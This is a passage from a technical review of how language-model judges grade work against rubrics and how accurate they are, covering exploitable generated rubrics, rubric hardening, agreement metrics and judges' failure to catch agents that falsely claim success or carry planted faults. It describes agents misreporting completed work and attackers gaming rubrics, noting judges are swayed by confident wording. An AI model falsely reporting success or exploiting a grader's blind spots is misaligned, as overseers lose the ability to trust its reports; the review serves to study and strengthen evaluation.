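| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

The full range on the 150 tasks was 8% to 26%, but rates differed greatly between types of task. For three Claude generators, the rate was 52–60% when the evidence was insufficient and zero when the question rested on a false premise. Chance also affects whether a model writes an exploitable rubric. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks, although a survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ widely from another model's.

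Qin and colleagues also turned each certificate directly into a rubric that gave no points to any answer making a forbidden claim. The attacker exploited none of these 45 rubrics. Better rubrics therefore seem possible for the same tasks, although the comparison is partly circular because the checker used the same certificates. The attacker exploited a crude rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging on 64% of the hard tasks, and it exploited rubrics from seven of the eleven generators even more often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria which false claim to make.

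A generator could avoid exploitation by rewarding every refusal to answer, so the benchmark includes 48 control tasks whose questions the documents do answer. Three Claude generators wrote rubrics for these tasks, and in all 144 cases the correct answer scored higher than both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer. However, the crude rubric also passed this check, so passing it rules out only the most extreme over-caution.

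### The same answers under three checkers

The measured rates depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5 for the hard tasks, along with attacks written by GPT-5.5 and the judge's scores. They kept all of these fixed and changed only the model that compared the attacks with the certificates:

| Checker | Rubrics counted as exploited |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
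| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

Nobody knows which checker is most accurate, because no person has independently labelled these answers. In an earlier test on 40 other answers, Claude Opus agreed with one of the researchers on 38, which is reassuring, but the sample was small and there was only one rater. GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter and rejected three of the supposedly honest reference answers. The researchers checked those three and found real departures from the certificates, including a figure credited to the wrong source.

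All three checkers flagged the same 15 attacks, which is good evidence that capable models sometimes write rubrics that reward unsupported claims. The checkers' agreement is not independent proof, though, because an error in a certificate would mislead all three. In the ivermectin case, anyone can see the faulty inference by reading the rubric, without relying on a checker. It is much less certain how often models write such rubrics. The 8–26% figure comes from tasks built to be impossible, where an attacker tried to exploit the rubric and Claude Opus 5 checked the result, so it is not an error rate for generated rubrics in general. Qin and colleagues also did not test whether the ranking of generators would change with another checker.

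How well a rubric works also depends on whether the answers were written to exploit it. In a smaller experiment on 18 hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and a rubric by Claude Opus was used to pick the best. This method chose an honest answer on all 13 tasks that had at least one, and the other five tasks had none. Overall, the chosen answers violated the certificate 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random choice. A transport department that uses a generated rubric to choose among ordinary drafts may do fairly well, even if an agent trying to beat the same rubric could fool it.

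### Repairing the rubric in advance

A simple remedy would be to ask the generator for a more careful rubric. Qin and colleagues tried this by adding an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, without hinting that the question might be unanswerable. On the hard tasks, exploitation fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With one rubric per task, only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. They also didn't check whether the new rubrics rewarded too much caution. The instruction may well help, but many of the rubrics were still exploitable.

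Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead attack each rubric before anyone uses it. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from an ordinary generated rubric. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. For the bus request, this could be a report that gives the price of one bus as the price of the fleet. If the judge gives the answer full marks, a second model, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the alleged fault is real and serious.

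If the answer is faulty, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault, such as adding a criterion that the total must cover every bus. The system accepts the change only if the faulty answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the new rubric still allows other valid answers. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

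Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. The figures are the average share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher on the rubric, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Rubric generated directly from the task | 70.1% |
| Best rival method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, but the attacker only describes possible faults | 71.7% |
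| RubricArmor, but the attacker writes answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The two reduced versions suggest that most of the gain comes from writing an actual bad answer and confirming that it is bad. The rubrics barely grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests. The benefit depends on the generator. On the same tests, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. When Yang and colleagues used the rubrics to train three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

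These tests show that the repaired rubrics are better for choosing between existing answers. Yang and colleagues cite *ImpossibleRubrics* but do not report an exploitation rate on it, so it is unclear how well their rubrics would withstand a new attacker. The method also takes many model calls per rubric, and it can only repair faults that the second model detects. On the ivermectin task, that model would have to detect that 0.0% is unsupported, and the three checkers often disagreed on that kind of judgement.

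## How a model applies a rubric and how its accuracy is measured

Once the bus rubric is finished, a judge applies it to each report. Often, each call to the judge covers one criterion. The judge receives the city's request, the report, a criterion such as "estimates the cost of an electric bus over at least ten years", and instructions on how to answer. It returns a verdict, usually with a short reason.

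*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that works this way. The judge marks each criterion "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a reason of one or two sentences that cites evidence. It uses "cannot assess" when the work contains too little information for a decision. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses whether a criterion marked this way is left out of the score, earns nothing, earns part of its points or counts as a failure. The reasons help people find mistakes, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that they are rationalisations after the fact, so a sensible reason doesn't show how the judge reached its verdict.

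Some work is too long for a judge to read in one call. In PaperBench, the judge gets the research paper, the full rubric, one leaf of that rubric to grade, and the agent's files. It ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten, so it could fail correct code that is in a lower-ranked file. The type of leaf also limits what the judge sees. For a leaf about results, it gets the output files and the run log but not the source code. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens (short pieces of text) and costs about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

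Graders need tools to judge other kinds of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, where the product may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an audio file. Its grader can open files and run Python, but it has no internet access and struggles with sounds other than speech. The paper marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable for such reasons. The grader compares a model's work with a professional's and picks the better one or declares a tie.

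A judge may also need to be given the right answer. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend writing it into any factual criterion, so that the judge only has to check the work against it. In the bus example, the criterion "states that the city has 214 diesel buses" would be safer than "states the size of the fleet correctly".

### The whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time

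Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a judge:

- *Single rubric*: one call contains the whole rubric and returns an overall score.
- *List of items*: each item on an expert's list gets its own call and a yes/no verdict, and code adds up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition*: a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
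- *Metaprompting*: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *Prompt optimisation*: software called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest errors on artificial examples.

Experts had already graded all the work on numerical scales. It consisted of 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology, and 70 attempts by agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows the average error with GPT-4.1 as the judge. An error of 0.10 means the scores were off by a tenth of the scale on average.

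| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best everywhere. RAND's headline result, a reduction in errors of 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to two weaker judges, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus, not to the other four methods. The more elaborate methods were also erratic. Prompt optimisation gave an error of 0.469 on harmful requests with GPT-4.1, but between 0.116 and 0.153 with the other four models. Dev and colleagues suspect it fitted the artificial examples too closely.

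These results are weak evidence against grading one criterion at a time. In criteria decomposition, a model wrote the criteria, so the errors may come from bad criteria rather than from grading them separately. The list of items is closer to how HealthBench works. On biology, it reduced the error for the three smaller models, including from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and might handle a long rubric better.

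Rao and Callison-Burch judge each criterion in a separate call by default, so that a judge's opinion of one quality doesn't influence its verdict on another. With separate verdicts, the developer can also see which criteria an agent failed. If only the total score matters, it therefore makes sense to try a single call first and to check any alternative against human grades.

In a small pilot, Dev and colleagues also had three non-experts grade the essays and three grade the biology answers. GPT-4.1 with the single rubric had an error 3 points lower than the non-experts on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

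### Better judges, examples and panels

Rao and Callison-Burch tested several judge settings on 80 artificial chatbot conversations, each with six criteria. Some criteria had several levels, so random guessing would be right less often than on yes/no questions. The first row shows how often each judge chose the reference label with the default settings, including three graded examples and a random order for the verdicts. The other rows show the change from the first row in percentage points.

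| Setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| No graded examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Fixed order of verdicts | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Same judge asked three or five times | up to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

The choice of judge mattered far more than any setting, and no setting helped all three judges. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. A model wrote the reference labels, although a second annotation pass covered 50 of the conversations.

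A majority vote of all three judges was right 57.1% of the time, worse than Gemini alone. Two weak judges can outvote a good one. A panel of equally good judges that make different mistakes could still be worth using, but this experiment didn't include one.

Adding five graded examples to the prompt slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on chemistry exam answers that people had marked, from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

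### Five measures of accuracy

Suppose 40 of 100 bus reports deserve to pass, according to experts. A judge grades all of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 good reports | 38 | 2 |
| 60 poor reports | 9 | 51 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree, here 89 out of 100. *Sensitivity* is the share of good work that the judge passes, here 38 out of 40, or 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of poor work that it fails, here 51 out of 60, or 0.85. Low sensitivity means many false fails, and low specificity means many false passes.

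Raw agreement can be high for a useless judge. If 90 of 100 reports are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its specificity is zero. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two graders who pass work at the same rates as these two but choose at random. In the table, the experts pass 40% and the judge passes 47%, so p_e is 0.40 × 0.47 + 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.506, and kappa is 0.78. The judge that passes everything gets zero. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives a real example. Its judge agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts, against 57.6% expected by chance, and its kappa was 0.91.

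*Macro-F1* gives passes and failures equal importance, even if one is much rarer. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses it for that reason. For each verdict c,

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where TP counts the times the judge correctly gave that verdict, FP the times it gave the verdict wrongly, and FN the times it should have given the verdict but didn't. In the table, F1 is 0.87 for passes and 0.90 for failures, and macro-F1 is the average, 0.89. The judge that passes everything gets 0.47.

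Swapping the judge's labels with the experts' turns every false pass into a false fail but leaves kappa and macro-F1 unchanged, so neither metric can show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative in the hotel case, where false passes matter most.

### How four benchmarks checked their graders

| Benchmark | Measure | Judge against experts | Experts against each other |
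| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | About the same in raw agreement (55–75% for both) |
| PaperBench | F1 | 0.83 | Human grades treated as correct |
| ResearchRubrics | Macro-F1, yes/no verdicts | 0.72–0.76 | At least 12–17 points higher |
| GDPval | Agreement on the better of two pieces of work | 65.7% | 70.8% |

HealthBench's check is the largest of the four, with 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two for each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports the original result for GPT-4.1, a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* closely reproduced this result on 3,000 cases, with a macro-F1 of 0.707.

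However, the physicians graded only 34 criteria that many conversations share. About 85% of the criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to AI Overviews were specific to one conversation, and the judge may be better or worse at grading those. A smaller comparison, on 52 of the conversations, was less favourable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that its English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

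Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the verdicts of seven outliers lowered this rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh physicians were not the cause. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

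Starace and colleagues tested several judges for PaperBench by comparing their grades with human grades of partial replications of five papers. The o3-mini judge reached an F1 of 0.83 at a cost of $66 per paper, while o1 reached 0.84 at $830. GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and reached only 0.73, and random guessing got 0.49. The human grades are treated as correct, so a human grader's mistake counts against the judge. Starace and colleagues still say that their judge is less accurate than an expert.

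The ResearchRubrics comparison covered 303 responses. Sharma and colleagues point out that their judges' agreement with people is higher than HealthBench's 0.709, but the benchmarks have different criteria and graders, so this doesn't show that the ResearchRubrics judges are better.

GDPval counts full agreement as 1 and a tie against a preference as half. On this measure, a coin toss scores 50%, the experts 70.8% and the model grader 65.7%. The grader therefore beats a coin toss by about three-quarters as much as the experts do, though Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as only 5% below the experts. They still recommend human experts, who take over an hour per comparison.

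A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still give worse scores than they do. If two experts disagree at random, their errors partly cancel out over many trials, but a lenient judge's errors don't, because they mostly raise the score. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 40% of the judge's scores were within ten points of a human's, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. That is fairly close, but the judge was also 6.4 points more lenient on average. When people reviewed the automatic grading, they called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, so reviewing a grade seems to be a weaker test than grading the work independently.

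The clinical reasoning benchmark has a fairer design. Three senior physicians graded the same 159 items without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. Each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements between those two, which shows how well an individual expert does on the same task. One weakness is that a smaller sample makes the test easier for the judge to pass. The judge can qualify if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes the physicians' average, and a smaller sample widens that interval.

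### How a judge's errors change the ranking

The judge in the bus example passes 47 reports, although only 40 deserve it. If p is the true pass rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the pass rate that the judge reports is

$$q = p \cdot Se + (1 - p)(1 - Sp)$$

The first term is the good work that the judge passes, and the second is the poor work that it passes. With p = 0.40, Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.85, the sum is 0.38 + 0.09 = 0.47.

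To recover the true rate, expand the second term and collect everything that contains p:

$$q = p\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In this example, the formula gives (0.47 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.80, or 40%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and poor work equally often.

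Now suppose a second agent deserves to pass only 30% of the time, but its failures are more persuasive. Its poor reports have neat cost tables with the wrong figures in them, and the judge's specificity on them falls to 0.70. The judge reports

$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.495$$

The second agent scores 49.5%, above the first agent's 47%. Correcting the second agent's score with the first agent's specificity gives (0.495 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80, or about 43%, so the worse agent still leads. The correct figure requires the second agent's own specificity, which gives (0.495 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 30%.

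Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the work as well as the judge, and benchmarks suggest that this happens in practice. In GDPval, the grader and the experts agreed most about weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement between humans also depends on which model produced the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), macro-F1 between two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models they graded. The problem may be worse for an agent trained against the judge, since training can reward failed work that persuades the judge.

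A small sample of human grades from each agent avoids the need to assume equal error rates. People grade a random sample of trials, and the average difference between their verdicts (h) and the judge's (j) corrects the judge's score on all the trials:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{j}_{\text{all}} + \overline{(h - j)}_{\text{sample}}$$

If people would pass 30% of the second agent's sample and the judge would pass 49.5%, the difference is −19.5 points, which brings the estimate back to 30%. The sample must be random, because if people grade only the cases that look suspicious, the average difference will be wrong for the rest.

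A better judge saves more human effort. Suppose people grade 100 trials from each agent and the judge grades thousands. For the first agent, adding the judge's grades reduces the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, from 4.9 points to 3.2. For the second agent, it falls only from 4.6 to 4.3, so the judge adds little. Even with the correction, 100 human grades per agent would not quite be enough to distinguish true rates of 40% and 30% at the usual level of statistical confidence, but 200 probably would.

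### Order, length and the judge's own family

Research from 2023 and 2024 found that many judges are sensitive to the order of the options, tend to favour longer answers, and often prefer answers from their own model. Newer measurements are less consistent.

The order effect can come from which of two answers appears first or from where each verdict appears in a list. Autorubric shuffles the verdicts and assigns points by verdict instead of by position. In the experiment above, shuffling raised accuracy by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4-nano, made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Llama. Shuffling takes little compute, but it makes a weak judge's position errors look random without correcting its verdicts.

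Length is harder to deal with, since longer reports often do contain more of what the rubric lists. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria was whether a reply was too short, about right or too long. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. This doesn't prove that the model prefers long replies, but it would rarely apply a rubric's penalty for padding. Autorubric has no specific correction for length. HealthBench Professional corrects for it with a deduction per character, but this penalises useful detail as well.

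The evidence on whether model judges favour models from their own family is mixed. GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agrees less with experts when it grades capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier research on self-preference. But lower agreement alone doesn't show favouritism, and experts also agree less with each other about stronger models.

Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on research agents don't show an obvious preference either. Two judges graded reports against 931 criteria:

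| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The Gemini judge preferred Gemini over OpenAI by a smaller margin than the Claude judge did, which suggests that it was not favouring its own family. More obviously, it gave all three agents higher scores. The two judges agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts (kappa 0.53), but they ranked the agents in the same order. An older Claude judge had put OpenAI slightly ahead of Gemini. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a small lead may depend on the choice of judge.

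Mehta and colleagues test each criterion before they use it. The criterion's author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer to change the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the test showed that the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author narrowed the criterion to poetic alliteration, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the poem.

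The same method could test for bias by making edits that should not change the verdict. For instance, someone could add three pages of repetition to a bus report, or have another model reword it without changing its content. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding length or style. These tests take little effort, but they find only the biases that someone thinks to look for, and a judge that passes them on a few reports may still be inaccurate on the next agent's work.

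## What judges miss in the record of an agent's run

A judge can grade a bus report by reading one finished text. In the hotel trial, the agent's reply to the guest comes at the end of a transcript of messages, tool calls and tool results. The reply says that the agent has added the request for a quiet room. To find out that this is false, the judge has to notice that no earlier call changed the booking. A missing call is easy to overlook, especially in a long task where dozens of other calls succeeded.

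Some transcripts don't contain enough evidence for a verdict. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies the mistakes judges make when grading agents that use phone apps. Some false fails happen because a change, such as a deleted database item, never shows on the screen. False passes happen when a screen looks like the right one but isn't, when the agent has done only part of the task, or when the judge overlooks a condition such as "cheapest". Customer-service transcripts can also be unclear. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that a successful trial can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as one where the agent gave up.

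### False claims of success

A trial is a *false success* if the agent claims to have finished the task but the simulator's records show that it didn't. Advani counted 616 false successes on tau2-bench, then tested whether judges could find them from the transcripts alone.

The test used about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani turned the two answers into a suspicion score. The measure of success was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half:

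$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two true successes scores of 0.4 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge would get 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

| Judge | Plain question | Closing message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Told to go turn by turn | Given the task specification |
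| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.535 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.513 | – |

No judge exceeded 0.65 with any of these prompts, or with a checklist of five things to verify. The task specification included the actions that the agent should have taken, which even the agent had not seen. Advani compares Sonnet's 0.632 with the specification to its best score of 0.640, and concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. But the specification was added to the plain question, so the fairer comparison is with Sonnet's 0.576 for the plain question alone. The specification then improved Sonnet's score by 0.056 and GPT-4o's by 0.041, and left Llama's unchanged.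 With about 200 trials, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the specification may have helped a little or not at all, and the judges did poorly even with it.

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the agents they graded were newer, so current models may do better. Naagarajan and Streif got a similar result with one Mistral judge and one prompt on 660 trials from the older tau-bench. The judge called 99% of the trials failures, and about 90% actually were, but its stated probabilities did not help identify the successes (AUROC 0.433).

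### Confident wording and long transcripts

Advani suggests that judges mistake confident language for evidence. On average, their failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for trials that ended with a claim of success than for trials that ended with an admission of failure. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. The difference becomes a problem when an agent sounds equally confident whether or not it did the work.

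The agent's wording can't fully explain the judges' errors, though. Removing the closing message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, and removing everything the agent wrote still left all five between 0.48 and 0.61. The judges were also bad at working out from the tool calls and results whether the agent had done the task.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agent's calls to personal apps. The best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that judges take a long series of actions as a sign of completion, but the low AUROC doesn't show that they missed the failures. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 trials in which the agent had correctly reported failure. All 200 trials were failures, so a judge that marked every one as a failure with equal confidence would score 0.5.

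Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, which means it usually rated the honest failures as more suspicious than the false successes. The number of actions may partly explain this, but the call counts don't follow a simple rule. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure (51 against 34), while on the easiest they made fewer (23 against 37). Length is also an unreliable guide to success. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline trials, longer transcripts predicted failure fairly well (AUROC 0.740), but in retail trials they did not (0.456).

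A direct test would add redundant steps to a transcript and check whether the judge's verdict changes. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) includes this among nine ways of damaging a transcript to test a judge. But its measurements cover only written answers and use one small judge model, so they don't show how often judges miss any of the nine kinds of damage.

As an alternative to judges, Advani trained a simple classifier on word patterns in the agents' closing messages. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If people reviewed the 10% of trials it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. The two figures come from different mixes of trials, as the reported precision implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's trials and 45% of the judge's. Adjusting for this difference raises the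 judge's figure to only about 16%, still far below the classifier's.

Unlike the judges, the classifier had labelled examples to learn from. It also learned the vocabulary of one business. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks, and half of the 10% of trials it ranked most suspicious were false alarms. It could help a company choose which trials to check, but it doesn't verify that a booking changed.

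### Planted faults

Another way to test a judge is to plant a mistake in a correct trial. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A scripted agent follows the company's procedure perfectly, then software changes one step and reruns the trial. The faulty transcript and the clean original differ only because of the planted mistake. The test used 300 faulty transcripts and 100 clean ones.

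Four of the six types of fault leave the agent's reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy, requests the policy for an invented product, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. The other two change the reply, because the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds an invented promise.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first judged each trial from the customer's request and the agent's reply. Its *recall*, the share of faults it flagged, was 34% to 76% on the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged. But the judge's input contained no sign of these faults. The request and reply were identical in the faulty and clean versions, so the judge flagged both or neither.

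Recall differed because the judge tended to flag some kinds of reply whether or not they contained an error. It flagged 23 of 34 clean replies that granted a refund, but none of 50 that referred the customer to a colleague because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. A wrong refund can occur only in a case with a refund, where the judge already tended to flag the reply. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to 20–26%.

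*Paired discrimination* removes this effect by subtracting the share of clean originals that the judge flags:

$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean original})$$

A judge that flags 70% of faulty trials and 70% of their clean originals has a recall of 70% but a Δ of zero. In the terms used for the bus reports, Δ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, both measured on matched pairs. The correction formula for pass rates divides by the same quantity.

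Mohammadi's reply-only judge had a Δ of zero on all four types. The problem was even clearer with a smaller Llama judge that was given every step. It flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts, so its recall was 99%, but it also flagged every clean one.

### Seeing the steps and checking them

When the same Qwen model saw the full transcript and had instructions to check each step, it flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean trials. Its Δ rose from 0 to 1. This is a huge improvement, but the judge had both more evidence and different instructions. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations:

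| Judge sees | Instruction | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, invented promise | Clean trials flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.18 | 16% |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0% |

Seeing the steps accounted for 0.69 of the gain, and the instruction accounted for the other 0.31. The instruction made a difference on only two types of fault, the repeated order look-up and the invented product. When the judge could see the steps, it flagged every skipped check and every wrong refund with either instruction.

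With no false alarms in 100 clean trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of a company's trials were faulty, a judge with that rate would be right about only 55% of the trials it flagged.

The judge did much worse on invented promises, even when it saw every step. In one transcript, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the trial mentioned one. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the trial with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences in the test, the judge flagged one, about an apology voucher, all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 trials.

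### Do the two studies conflict?

Advani's judges did not consistently improve when they went turn by turn, while Mohammadi's gained 0.31 from checking each step. This is partly because the two studies started from different instructions. Advani simply asked whether the agent completed the task. Under Mohammadi's "judge the reply" instruction, judges were to report a fault only when the reply gave them a reason to, which directed them away from mistakes in the steps. Changing that instruction removed a restriction that Advani's judges never had.

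The faults were different too. Mohammadi's clean trials all follow nearly the same six steps, so one planted deviation stands out against the written procedure. Advani's trials are real failures from eight families of models, in conversations that can go wrong in many ways. They also all end in false claims, and the closest planted fault is the invented promise, which Mohammadi's judge mostly missed. For a judge that gives only yes/no verdicts, the two measures are related by

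$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \Delta}{2}$$

so a Δ of 0.18 on invented promises corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59. That is within the range of Advani's results, even though the judges and environments were different. On false claims, then, the two studies roughly agree.

A test with failures that arose naturally supports this. Mohammadi had the Qwen model run the support desk itself for 60 trials, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13. The step-checking judge flagged only six. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case. The same judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, where the agent only promised to get back to the customer. The judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 11 of the 13 faulty trials. But it also flagged 18 of the 47 trials that the checker passed, while the step-checking judge flagged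 four of them. These numbers are small, and the checker can't detect every type of fault.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is a larger test of evidence and instructions. It uses six judge models and 416 faults planted in trials where agents work with de-identified patient records. The table shows the results for faults that left the agent's final answer unchanged.

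| Judge sees | Instruction | Δ | Correct trials flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer | Overall assessment | −0.01 | 56% |
| Answer and tool calls | Overall assessment | 0.49 | 44% |
| Full transcript | Overall assessment | 0.80 | 8% |
| Full transcript | Check each step | 0.81 | 6% |
| Full transcript | Clinical safety checklist | 0.83 | 6% |

When judges saw the full transcript, the wording of the instruction barely mattered for these faults. For faults that did change the final answer, Δ was lower when judges checked each step (0.59) than when they assessed the run as a whole (0.69). Most of the evidence therefore favours showing judges the tool results before spending much time on the prompt. One of Ghafouri's eight fault types is a false claim that the agent placed an order, but the pooled figures don't show how well judges detected it.

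Judges can also do much better than chance on natural failures. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested them on 292 web-browsing trials that experts had labelled. When the language-model judges passed a trial, they were right 77–89% of the time, although they passed only 35–65% of the real successes. They saw the text of the final web page, which often shows whether the task is done. The failures also included some without a false claim of success, so many were probably easier to spot than Advani's.

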